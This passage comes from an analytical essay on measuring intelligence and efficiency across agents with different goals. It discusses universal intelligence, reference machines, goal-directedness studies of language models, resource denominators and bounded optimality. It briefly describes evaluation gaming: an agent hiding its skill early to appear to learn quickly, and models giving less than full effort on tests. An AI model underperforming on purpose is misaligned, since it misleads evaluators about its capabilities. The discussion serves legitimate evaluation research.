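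To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, all adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples. In the first, the agent guesses how many of two weighted coins will land heads. In the second, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The third is a playground slide. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives over five times as much as resting at the bottom for both turns. Agent A keeps good statistics but has a poor memory and does not plan ahead. Agent B remembers and plans but is slow to learn the odds. The program lengths and rewards below are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

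| Environment | Program length, machine 1 | Program length, machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted coins | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternation | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

On machine 1, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.3/8 + 0.4/16 = 0.2875, and agent B scores 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.8/16 = 0.275. B's score is about 96% of A's, although B earns more in two of the three environments.

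The measure favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, would score very low because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that records which actions have led to reward. The measure also has an extreme preference for simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the others. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The formula also ignores how much computation the agent uses.

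Universal intelligence puts all agents on one scale by assuming that they all want reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains that the measure covers only agents with this goal because otherwise an agent could score well just by having a utility function with high values. A paperclip maximizer could therefore score badly however intelligent it was, as it could with McCane's standard reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an even clearer case, an agent that minimizes reward perfectly. This agent gets the lowest possible score, although its task is exactly as hard as maximizing reward, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. To use the measure on agents with other goals, we would have to give them something they value in return for the reward they earn.

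### How the reference machine can reorder agents

The agents and their rewards are the same as before, but on machine 2 the alternation program is shorter than the coin program. Agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.3/4 + 0.4/16 = 0.2125, and agent B scores 0.5/8 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.3125. B is now ahead, and A's score is 68% of B's.

Hibbard describes a 2009 result that shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half its expected reward in that environment. Such a machine gives the chosen environment a program one digit long, so that its weight is 1/2, and makes all other programs so long that their combined weight is negligible. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks among the most intelligent agents on this measure.

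Leike and Hutter proved that even AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. For example, an environment can give a reward of 0 forever after the first action AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also showed that any computable way of acting, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like with a suitable reference machine.

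The choice of machine matters much less when the task is only to predict a sequence. A predictor based on the same weights makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. But an agent that acts may wrongly judge an option to be dangerous, avoid it forever, and so never discover the mistake.

So far nobody has found a clearly natural reference machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to allow only machines for which a short program can translate to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Requiring short translations may also fail to exclude bad machines. One of Leike and Hutter's bad machines can run any ordinary program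 with only about 10 extra digits, yet on it AIXI follows an arbitrary rule unless it expects the rule to earn less than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

### Estimating the score by sampling

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the definition into a test that runs on real computers. The test generates environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Shorter programs come up more often, so simpler environments get more weight, as the definition requires. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled environments.

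Some random programs never finish, so Legg and Veness discard any that need more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90% stay within the limit. They also run each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. They compare two agents on the same sample of programs, since otherwise one might seem better only because its sample was easier.

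The test still depends on the choice of language. BF favours small mathematical puzzles, whereas a language designed for handling lists would make environments built from lists more common. Legg and Veness argue that the most powerful agents would do well on any reference machine if they could practise on samples first. In the environment that defeats AIXI, for example, practice would show which first action to avoid. For weaker agents, they suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each problem is as common in the test as in reality. This is reasonable for forecasting what machines will do, but the score then measures how well an agent is suited to our world.

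Test designers also need to understand the agents they are testing. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) argues that an assessor can rank another learner both accurately and efficiently only if the two are cognitively similar. If so, short tests designed by humans will be least reliable for the unfamiliar minds that the orthogonality thesis is about.

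### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's notions of efficiency don't require a common list of tasks, because they compare an agent with an observer who judges it by the agent's own goal. According to the Arbital article, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you could not predict that its estimate would be 10% too high. If you had a good reason to expect that error, the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct it. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't improve on the strategy it chose for achieving its goal.

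A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, though only at chess. When it makes a move that looks bad, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to think might still find a real mistake.

Corporations are not efficient even relative to ordinary investors. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had already recognized that keeping the executive was a mistake. They could not make money by correcting it, so it lasted for years. According to the article, if some company were instrumentally efficient, we could get the best nuclear power plant that humans can imagine just by offering it the right contract. This paid-agent procedure fails here because companies make mistakes that outsiders can see.

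This kind of efficiency is a threshold, so it doesn't give a percentage. Suppose one chess program beats another in 99 games out of 100. A casual player can't improve on the moves of either, so both are efficient relative to that player, but that doesn't show how far apart they are. Two agents can also be efficient relative to each other, as two perfect players of noughts and crosses are. A paperclip maximizer and a medical agent could both be efficient relative to all of humanity even if one were only half as capable as the other.

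Christiano objected that little depends on this threshold. He read epistemic efficiency as roughly "smarter in every way", whereas most discussions are about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. He argued that passing the threshold doesn't suddenly change the safety problem or an AI's economic value, only how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. He thought superintelligence in this sense was sufficient for many important effects but necessary for almost none of them.

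Yudkowsky replied that we should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, and that markets and game-playing programs already provide examples. He also found the concept useful in arguments, because if someone predicts that a powerful AI will follow a certain plan, and we can think of one that would serve its goal better, we have good reason to doubt the prediction. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. Both points seem right, but Christiano's matters more here, because a test that uses a figure such as 95% needs a measure that comes in degrees.

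### Separating ability from effort

A high score on a shared task shows ability, unless the agent was lucky. A low score could mean that the agent lacks the ability or that it did not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in language models, AI systems that produce text. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

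GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score for acting at random, and R_c is the average the model could reach by making full use of its abilities. GD is 1 when the model reaches R_c, even if that score is poor, and 0 when it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a careful model will measure several times. With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability would let it average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. (The last two heights are invented.)

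To find R_c, the researchers first asked the model to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers in which a builder makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The fourth task combined all of these. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

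Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers from those measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers but no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

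A longer conversation was not the main cause, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. All eight models are out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

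The method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. Suppose a model has so little interest in blocks that it measures each one only once, even when measuring is the whole task. The researchers would then underestimate its ability, R_c would fall to match its actual results, and its measured goal-directedness would be 1. An indifferent paperclip maximizer could therefore look like a weak agent doing its best.

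Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grids with walls, then trained simple programs to reconstruct from its internal activity where it represented itself and the goal. The reconstructed maps were rough, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. Such evidence helps separate ability from effort, because a wrong turn that fits a mistaken map suggests poor perception rather than indifference.

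Their experiments also included an instrumental goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model had to fetch a key first, and it succeeded every time. Its moves were almost as accurate on the way to the key (98.6% optimal) as on the way to the final goal (99.2%), so at least for this model, an instrumental goal was about as easy to pursue as a final one. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

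### Whether payment makes language models try harder

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came close to testing the paid-agent procedure on language models. They asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with about 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The researchers compared work done for outcomes the model ranked high with work done for outcomes it ranked low, and the judges did not know which was which.

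The judges preferred the work done for the better prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when the researchers added an instruction stressing the need to perform well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. The prizes also had some effect, since work done for a harmful prize won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated prize. The models may not have believed that the sponsor would deliver the prize, and the procedure only works if the agent believes the promise. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a model will show its full ability when offered something it prefers.

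Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with money. They asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100, and the ratings correlated moderately with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41). Promising $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose a task, but encouragements of this kind did not consistently improve their work. Telling a model that the task was meaningless reliably made its work worse. When Everitt and colleagues earlier told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but stayed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

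More capable models may be harder to test fairly. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose tasks that they then had to carry out. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. If the same preferences also affect how hard a model works on assigned tasks, a tedious test might underestimate the most capable models by the largest margin.

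## Counting the resources an agent uses

One agent can beat another on a shared task just because it has a bigger computer or more time, so the 95% test requires equivalent resources. To apply the test, we have to know what each agent used and when two different sets of resources count as equivalent.

### Dividing by resources

In *Optimization*, a blog post of 2008, Yudkowsky mentions a senior AI researcher who wanted to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this treated spending as if it were output. He proposed measuring optimization power, the number of bits by which an outcome beats chance, and dividing it by the resources used:

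intelligence = optimization power / resources used.

If the measure did not divide by the resources used, an exhaustive search would usually score highest, as a commenter on the post observed. The division also explains why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards, although no engineer can yet build a butterfly. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10^44 experiments. He expects that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs.

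The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He wanted to use a production function, which gives a system's output on a particular task for every combination of inputs. A bakery's production function, for example, gives the number of loaves it can bake with any given amounts of flour, oven space and labour. We can use the function to calculate how much output rises when one input rises slightly and the others stay the same.

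Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and conceded that dividing optimization by the resources used is a "very naive method". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

A comparison with random search supports him. Suppose, generously, that random search can test one option per operation. With a trillion operations, its best find will be roughly a one-in-a-trillion result, or about 40 bits, so the first mind does no better than random search. With two trillion operations, random search reaches only about 41 bits. The second mind's 80-bit result is some 600 billion times rarer than the best result random search would find.

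Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson's rates of increase are ratios too, of extra output to extra resources, and asked whether they were much less naive. They are in one respect, because a production function gives the output for every budget. Suppose agent A gets 40 bits from one unit of computation and 45 from two, while agent B gets 25 and 80. A is more efficient with the small budget and B with the large one, and no single ratio can express both facts. A commenter noted that Yudkowsky's own example omits how either mind would do with the other's resources, and suggested that intelligence might include the ability to use more resources. A human mind with ten times the memory, for example, might only be overwhelmed.

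Drawing the curves is difficult, though. Hanson himself said the hard part would be grouping many different tasks and inputs into a few categories and deciding which inputs count as intelligence.

Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. One mind ranks above another if it achieves at least as much with no more of any resource, and does strictly better in at least one respect. The minds that achieved 40 and 80 bits are unranked against each other, because the one that achieved more also used more. A third mind that got 60 bits from a trillion operations would rank above the 40-bit mind but be unranked against the 80-bit mind. A partial ordering could show that a paperclip maximizer is at least as efficient as some rival, but not that it is 95% as efficient.

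### Why resources do not add up

Dividing by total resources requires adding up processor time, memory, energy and data, and there is no obvious way to do that. Computing cycles are fungible, meaning that one is as good as another, but information mostly isn't. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so we learn little by adding up gigabytes. Yudkowsky asked how many resources he uses when he draws on a thousand unique memories to write a unique essay, and there seems to be no sensible answer.

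Economists add up different kinds of resources by using their market prices. But prices depend on people's judgments of what things are worth, and Yudkowsky objected that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. The method also fails when we want to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because setting prices is part of what we are trying to measure.

We could instead use the agent's own valuations. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a rational AI will balance its resources until it could gain nothing by moving a unit of computing power from one task to another. We could then value each resource by how much expected utility an extra unit gives that agent. However, an outside observer can't tell whether the agent has got the balance right. If an AI would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, a unit of memory may be twice as useful, or the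 AI may be half as good at using its processors as it could be.

Agents with different goals can also value the same resources differently without either making a mistake. Suppose the paperclip maximizer uses 10 units of memory and 20 of processing, and the medical agent uses 20 of memory and 10 of processing. A unit of memory is worth two units of processing to the paperclip maximizer, but only half a unit of processing to the medical agent.

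| Whose valuation we use | Paperclip maximizer's total | Medical agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer's | 40 | 50 |
| Medical agent's | 50 | 40 |

Each agent is more efficient than the other if we value resources the way it does. We can avoid this problem by giving both agents identical machines, energy and time, so that we don't have to compare amounts of different resources. This works less well for data, since the same library may help with one goal more than the other.

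It is also unclear whether to count the work that went into an agent before it started acting. As an alternative to dividing, *Optimization* suggests measuring the prior cognitive optimization needed to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. That prior work could go back a long way. A commenter said he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but would probably get no further than a litter or a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he speaks of "optimization processes" and not just optimizers. A nuclear power plant, for example, requires an economy and a history of science as well as engineers.

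When testing the orthogonality thesis, I think the work of designing an agent should not count as a resource the agent uses, because the thesis is about which agents can exist. If a paperclip maximizer takes a hundred years to design and its rival takes ten, but both perform equally well on the same machine, the paperclip maximizer passes the 95% test. But anyone forecasting which machines people will build has to count the extra ninety years.

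Another commenter doubted that efficiency makes sense for an agent's final goal. He counted something as a resource only if it can serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. An engineer can use energy saved on one project for another, but a paperclip maximizer has no other project. It can use saved energy only to make more paperclips, so if it finishes with energy to spare, it has probably made a mistake. This is a good reason to compare what agents achieve with a fixed budget, instead of dividing what they achieve by what they spend.

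### Goertzel's ratio

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel turned the idea of dividing by resources into a formula. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, started from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments. He made three changes:

1. He let the user choose how much weight each environment gets, so that the measure can concentrate on realistic ones.
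2. He separated goals from environments. The agent is told its goal, and its reward depends on how well it achieves that goal over a suitable period.
3. He divided the reward by the computational resources the agent used.

He calls the result efficient pragmatic general intelligence. As he restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), it is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × (η(Q) / Q) × V(π, μ, g, T),

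summed over environments μ, goals g, periods T and amounts of resources Q. Here ν is the weight of the environment, and γ is the weight of the goal in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the period suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. V is the reward the agent can expect, and η(Q) is the probability that it uses Q units of resources.

With only one environment, goal and period, the weights drop out and the score is V multiplied by the average of 1/Q. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 that always uses 4 units scores 0.2. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 that always uses 9 units scores 0.1, so the formula ranks it lower although it does the job better.

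Averaging 1/Q can give an agent a higher score just because its resource use varies, even if it achieves no more and uses the same amount on average. Suppose two agents both expect a reward of 0.8 and use 5 units on average. One always uses 5 units and scores 0.16. The other uses 1 unit half the time and 9 units the other half, and scores 0.44.

Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into a single number Q "for simplicity", so his formula needs the conversion rates that we don't have. He also mentions that we could instead treat low use of each resource as a separate objective and look for agents that no other agent beats on every objective. This doesn't need conversion rates, and it leads back to Yudkowsky's partial ordering.

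Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, consider any such division "seriously flawed" because of what they call hyperactive agents, which act at random but extremely fast. Such an agent can score highly because its tiny reward is divided by an even smaller amount of resources. An agent that expects a reward of only 0.01 but uses 0.001 units would score 10 on Goertzel's measure, fifty times as much as the agent that scored 0.2.

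One recommended approach is to give the agent a fixed budget of computing time, which it divides into two phases. In the learning phase, it can experiment freely and its rewards don't count. When it decides it is ready, it switches permanently to the evaluation phase, the environment resets, and its score is the average reward per completed episode. Because the score is an average, the agent can't gain by rushing through many bad episodes. The separate learning phase also removes the need to reward improvement, which an agent could exploit by hiding its skill in the early episodes and then appearing to learn quickly.

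This design is good for comparing agents with different goals because they don't have to work in similar ways. One agent can use most of its budget on trial and error while another reasons from the start. But we still have to choose the size of the budget, and if the agents' production functions cross, as A's and B's do, that choice can determine which agent does better.

### Watts per intelligence

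Energy is a tempting denominator because every physical agent uses it and we can measure it in the same unit for all of them. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides an agent's power consumption by its weighted score on a finite list of tasks:

Φ = P / I, where I = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ.

P is power in watts, wᵢ is the difficulty weight of task i, and Pᵢ is the agent's performance on it, from 0 to 1. A lower Φ is better. If an agent scores 0.9 on a task with weight 1 and 0.5 on a task with weight 3, its intelligence I is 2.4. If it uses 240 watts, Φ is 100 watts per unit of intelligence.

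Perrier then derives a lower limit for Φ from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Call this amount c. The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent's task requires at least N irreversible operations, such as overwriting a memory. Real hardware uses more energy than the minimum by some factor F, so the total energy is F × N × c.
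2. Dividing by the running time t gives the power, F × N × c / t.
3. Assume that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, so that I ≤ α × N for some constant α.

It follows that

Φ ≥ (F × c) / (α × t).

There are therefore two ways to lower the limit for a given running time. Better hardware reduces F, and better algorithms raise α, the amount of intelligence gained per irreversible operation. α matters more here because it describes the agent's thinking rather than its chips, but Φ combines α and F. In Perrier's example, the same algorithm runs on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip and a chip that imitates neurons, and Φ falls with each change of chip.

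The assumption in step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Perrier justifies it by saying that planning merges and forgets imagined futures, and that these operations are irreversible, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far this approach generalizes. Nobody has measured α for a real agent, so the limit has no numerical value yet. Power is also a questionable choice of numerator. A machine that does the same work with the same energy over twice the time uses half as many watts, so it appears twice as efficient.

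### Farrell's distance to the frontier

In 1957, the economist M. J. Farrell proposed a way to compare producers, such as farms and factories, that expresses efficiency as a percentage without adding unlike resources together. His method starts from the efficiency frontier, the best results that anyone can get from each combination of inputs.

Suppose that an agent uses 10 units of processing and 5 of memory to make a million paperclips, and that the best producers could make as many with 8 and 4. We can then shrink both of the agent's inputs to 80% before we reach the frontier, so its technical efficiency is 80%. We don't need prices for this calculation, because we shrink every input by the same factor.

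Prices are needed only to calculate a separate figure, price efficiency, which depends on whether the agent chose the cheapest mix of inputs. Suppose processing costs $1 a unit and memory $2. The mix of 8 units of processing and 4 of memory then costs $16. If the cheapest mix on the frontier is 10 units of processing and 1 of memory, which costs $12, the agent's price efficiency is 12/16, or 75%. Its overall efficiency is 80% × 75% = 60%, which is also the lowest possible cost, $12, divided by the $20 the agent spent.

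Technical efficiency is probably the best of these tools for the 95% test. We could measure how far the paperclip maximizer is from the frontier for making paperclips and how far the medical agent is from the frontier for curing patients, and compare the two percentages. However, the result depends on whom we include when we draw each frontier. Suppose wanting paperclips makes every agent slow-witted. If we draw the paperclip frontier using only agents that want paperclips, the best of these dull agents scores 100%, and the defect disappears from the comparison. To detect it, we have to include agents that make paperclips for pay, like the people in the story of the aliens. (Whether a best possible agent exists at all is a further question.)

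### Two meanings of 95%

Farrell's percentage compares the inputs that agents need to produce equal output. The 95% test can also be read as comparing the output they produce from equal inputs, and the two readings can give very different results.

Random search, for example, needs about 2^b trials to find a result worth b bits. Suppose a rival agent gets 40 bits, which would take random search about 2^40 trials. An agent that gets 95% as much, or 38 bits, has done only as well as a search with a quarter as many trials. But an agent with 95% of the rival's effective trials, perhaps because it wastes the other 5%, loses only log2(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits, and still gets 99.8% of the rival's result.

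| Rival's result | Share of the rival's trials needed for 95% of its bits | Share of the rival's bits reached with 95% of its trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 71% | 99.3% |
| 40 bits | 25% | 99.8% |
| 80 bits | 6% | 99.9% |

If we measure results in bits, the test is very lenient on agents that waste computation. An agent that wasted 70% of its trials would still get 38.3 of the 40 bits and pass. If we instead measure the computation needed for equal results, the same agent fails badly.

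Real agents don't search at random, and the difference between the readings depends on how quickly returns diminish. For work such as checking medical scans one after another, results rise in proportion to computation, and the two readings agree. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky sets out an argument that most interesting tasks are more like random search, because each equal improvement in performance requires multiplying the computing power. He responds that if each step were exponentially harder, one might expect evolution to have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. It is also evidence about designing a mind, which may have different returns from the computation a finished mind uses on a problem.

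### What a correct answer costs

People who evaluate current AI systems often use money as the denominator, because companies publish prices. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, adapt Farrell's ideas to language models. A model's cost-of-pass on a problem is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success.

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 20% of the time, we need five attempts on average, so the cost per correct answer, or cost-of-pass, is 50 cents. A model that costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a lower cost-of-pass, about 33 cents, even though each attempt costs three times as much. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of checking which answers are correct.

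The frontier is the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert, whom Erol and colleagues assume to be right nearly every time. When they paired each model with an expert who could take over whenever that was cheaper, the models' ranking by cost depended on the task. On sums with two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, Llama cost over five times as much as o1. These models date from 2024, and costs have changed a great deal since. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the period the study covered, the cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months.

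Frontier models can now do calculations that would occupy a specialist for a day. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The agents could search the web and write their own programs. Dividing each agent's total cost and total tokens (the pieces of text it read or wrote) by the number of problems it solved gives these figures:

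| Agent | Problems solved | Dollars per solved problem | Million tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 2.37 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 5.23 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 2.79 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1.39 | 38.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 14.84 | 46.3 |

DeepSeek is the most efficient agent per dollar and the second least efficient per token. It used about 50 times as many tokens per solved problem as GPT-6 Astra, but its tokens are much cheaper. Neither column measures computation directly, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one, and most of these tokens were earlier text that the provider had stored and could reuse with little computation.

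The dollar column also leaves out the problems that an agent failed to solve. Suppose we pay an expert $500 to solve each of those. Getting all 50 answers then costs about $616 with GPT-6 Astra, which failed on one problem, and about $11,500 with DeepSeek, which failed on 23. DeepSeek would be the cheaper choice only if the expert charged less than about $3.60 a problem. So a low cost per success doesn't make an agent efficient at the whole job, for much the same reason that Schaul and colleagues distrust hyperactive agents.

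Prices also depend on things unrelated to an agent's thinking. At the standard rates, GLM's runs with and without web access would have cost $683, but Chandra and colleagues had a subscription and paid $180. Pricing also changed a score in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures with a limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI had not yet published its prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the researchers first used those of an older model. When they applied the real prices, they found that one of the three conjectures GPT-6 Astra had resolved had cost $405, and they removed it from the score.

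Ranking agents by time gives yet another order. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reports the time and money various models used per task in physics research. One setting of GPT-5.6 Luna took 1.04 hours on average and cost $0.68, while one setting of GPT-5.6 Sol took 0.42 hours and cost $2.79. Even if the results were equally good, which model was more economical would depend on whether the user was shorter of time or money. The type of average also matters. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra had a mean cost of $26.91 per task but a median of only $15.24, because a few tasks were very expensive.

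### Energy per answer

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how efficiently models small enough for a personal computer answer questions. They used accuracy per watt, which is the share of questions answered successfully divided by average power. They also used accuracy per joule, which is the same share divided by the energy used per question, or power multiplied by time.

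Whether we measure power or energy can change which system ranks as more efficient. Suppose two equally accurate systems answer the same question. One uses 50 watts for 100 seconds, and the other uses 100 watts for 10 seconds. The slow system is twice as efficient per watt but only a fifth as efficient per joule, because it uses 5,000 joules and the fast system uses 1,000. Energy is the better denominator for comparing agents, since an agent with a fixed supply of energy can answer five times as many questions with the fast system. Power matters more when heat is the limit, as in a laptop.

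In the study, the best local model of each year, on the best local hardware, became 5.3 times as accurate per watt between 2023 and 2025. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1, and lower power consumption contributed a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. Better models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but hardware contributed 5.9, because newer chips also answer faster. Measuring efficiency per joule instead of per watt therefore makes better chips, rather than better models, the main cause of progress.

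Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the choice of denominator did not change the rankings of the systems they tested. But the 95% test also depends on the size of the gaps between systems, which changed considerably. Running the same models, Apple's M4 Max chip was 71% as efficient per watt as Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip, but only 43% to 63% as efficient per joule.

Even accuracy per joule depends on more than the quality of a model. When a data-centre chip handled 64 questions at once instead of one, its accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. If two agents with different goals ran on different hardware, or if one received its questions in batches, such effects could easily hide a 5% difference in how well they think.

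### Training

The costs so far are for using a trained model. They leave out the data and computation that went into training it, which is the past design work that *Optimization* considered counting. When Chandra and colleagues took away web access, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, and its cost per solved problem fell from $2.37 to $2.07. Claude Opus 5.5 solved as many as before. Many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers that a human would have to look up, so the models had apparently memorized large parts of the literature during training.

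Developers track training with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They can measure the efficiency of training by the amount of computation or data needed to reach a given loss. These two measures can favour different methods, since training on the same text repeatedly needs less text but more computation.

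## Choosing the best possible agent as the standard

The 95% test compares a paperclip maximizer with "any other agent" that has equivalent resources. If there is a best possible agent, we only need to compare the paperclip maximizer with that one. Farrell's frontier assumes that such a limit exists. For computer programs, that depends on whether we fix the machine they run on.

### Bounded optimality

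A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. In a complicated environment, no real agent can do this, because calculating the best action takes time and the situation changes in the meantime. For example, a chess program that eventually finds the right move may take 10^50 times too long.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. Choose a machine M, a set of environments E with a probability for each, and a utility function. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility when M runs the program l. The bounded-optimal program is then

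l_opt = the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), out of all programs that M can run.

This definition ranks whole programs instead of single actions, so it automatically accounts for the time spent thinking. A program that thinks for too long misses its deadline and gets a lower score.

A best chess program exists because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs. Eight megabytes is 2^26 bits, which allows at most 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the highest expected score under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

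A small example from Russell and Subramanian shows how the standard works. An agent has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the actions they recommend are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline will arrive at some random moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then use the best recommendation it has. These are the expected scores of two programs:

| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
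|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure, then 5-second procedure | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.21 | 0.455 |

No other sequence beats the first program on the original machine or the second program on the faster one. The best program therefore depends on the hardware, so an agent can meet the standard on one machine but not on another. On the original machine, the second program reaches 84% of the best score. It would need a machine only 9% faster to match that score, so it is about 92% efficient when measured by computation.

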